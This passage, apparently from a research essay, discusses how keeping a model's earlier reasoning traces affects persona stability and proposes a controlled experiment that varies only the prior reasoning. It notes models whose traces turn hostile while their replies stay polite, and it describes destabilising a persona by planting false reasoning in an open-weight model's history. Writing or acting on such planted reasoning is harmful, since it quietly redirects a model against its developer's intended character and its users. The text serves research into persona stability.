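Retaining a trace is riskiest when the trace is worse than the reply. Marks and colleagues mention that Gemini models sometimes express extreme distress when they struggle with coding tasks. Suppose a model writes in its trace that the user is an idiot and the task is hopeless, then replies politely. If the trace is retained, the model rereads its hostile text on the next turn and may continue in the same mood. Deleting the trace lets the next turn start from the polite reply, but this would help much less if the reply was also hostile.

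Someone could also destabilize a persona deliberately by inserting text into its past reasoning, because models tend to continue from planted reasoning as if they had written it. Authentication tags make this harder on closed services, but someone running an open-weight model can put anything in the history. A false line about the persona's aims could then affect every later turn.

Old traces could also protect a persona. If the model notes early on that a user is trying to provoke it and that it should stay calm, rereading that note might help it stay calm at the twentieth insult. Keeping old traces might therefore stabilize a persona after a good start and make it harder for the model to recover after a bad one.

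### A proposed test

A decisive experiment would vary only the model's earlier reasoning, which no published study seems to have done. Researchers would take long conversations with an open-weight model and, as Ding and colleagues did, copy each one at several points. Every copy would have the same system prompt and visible messages but different earlier reasoning traces.

| Earlier reasoning in the copy | Purpose |
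|---|---|
| None | Shows how stable the persona is without old traces |
| The model's own traces | Tests retention |
| Traces of the same length from another conversation with the same model | Controls for adding more reasoning |
| Meaningless filler of the same length | Controls for length alone |

If $S$ is a stability score, the effect of retention splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{none}} = (S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{other}}) + (S_{\text{other}} - S_{\text{none}})$$

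The first part is the benefit of the model's own reasons, as the diary comparison predicts. The second is the effect of having any reasoning text at all. An unrelated trace might confuse the model and make traces of its own reasoning seem more helpful than they are. The researchers should therefore also test traces from a second run of the same scripted conversation, which would fit the topic but could contain different reasons.

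The researchers should score style, values and commitments separately. For style, they could count hedges and expressive words and measure message length, so that the score doesn't depend entirely on a judge model. For values, they could offer the tutor an easy way to finish the lesson that would leave the student with a poorer understanding, and see what it does. For commitments, they could check whether it still withholds the hint. They should also ask the model to describe itself, but only to compare the description with its behavior.

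Each score should have two versions, one for how closely the model matches its own earlier behavior and one for how closely it matches the persona the developer intended. As the calculation with two characters shows, rereading could make the model more consistent with itself without bringing it closer to the intended persona. Half the conversations should start with a mistake or a hostile trace, to test whether keeping past reasoning makes the problem more persistent.

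The experiment should include both models that normally keep old reasoning traces and models that normally lose them, because a model's reaction to an unfamiliar format could look like a change of character. With 400 conversations per condition, a rise from 70% to 80% in how often the tutor puts understanding first would have a 95% interval of about 6 points either way, so the experiment could detect a change of that size but not a small one.

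Copying finished conversations shows how old reasoning traces affect the next reply, but it misses effects that build up as each reply influences the one after it. The researchers would also need to run whole conversations, some keeping the traces from the first turn onward and some deleting them, to measure those effects.
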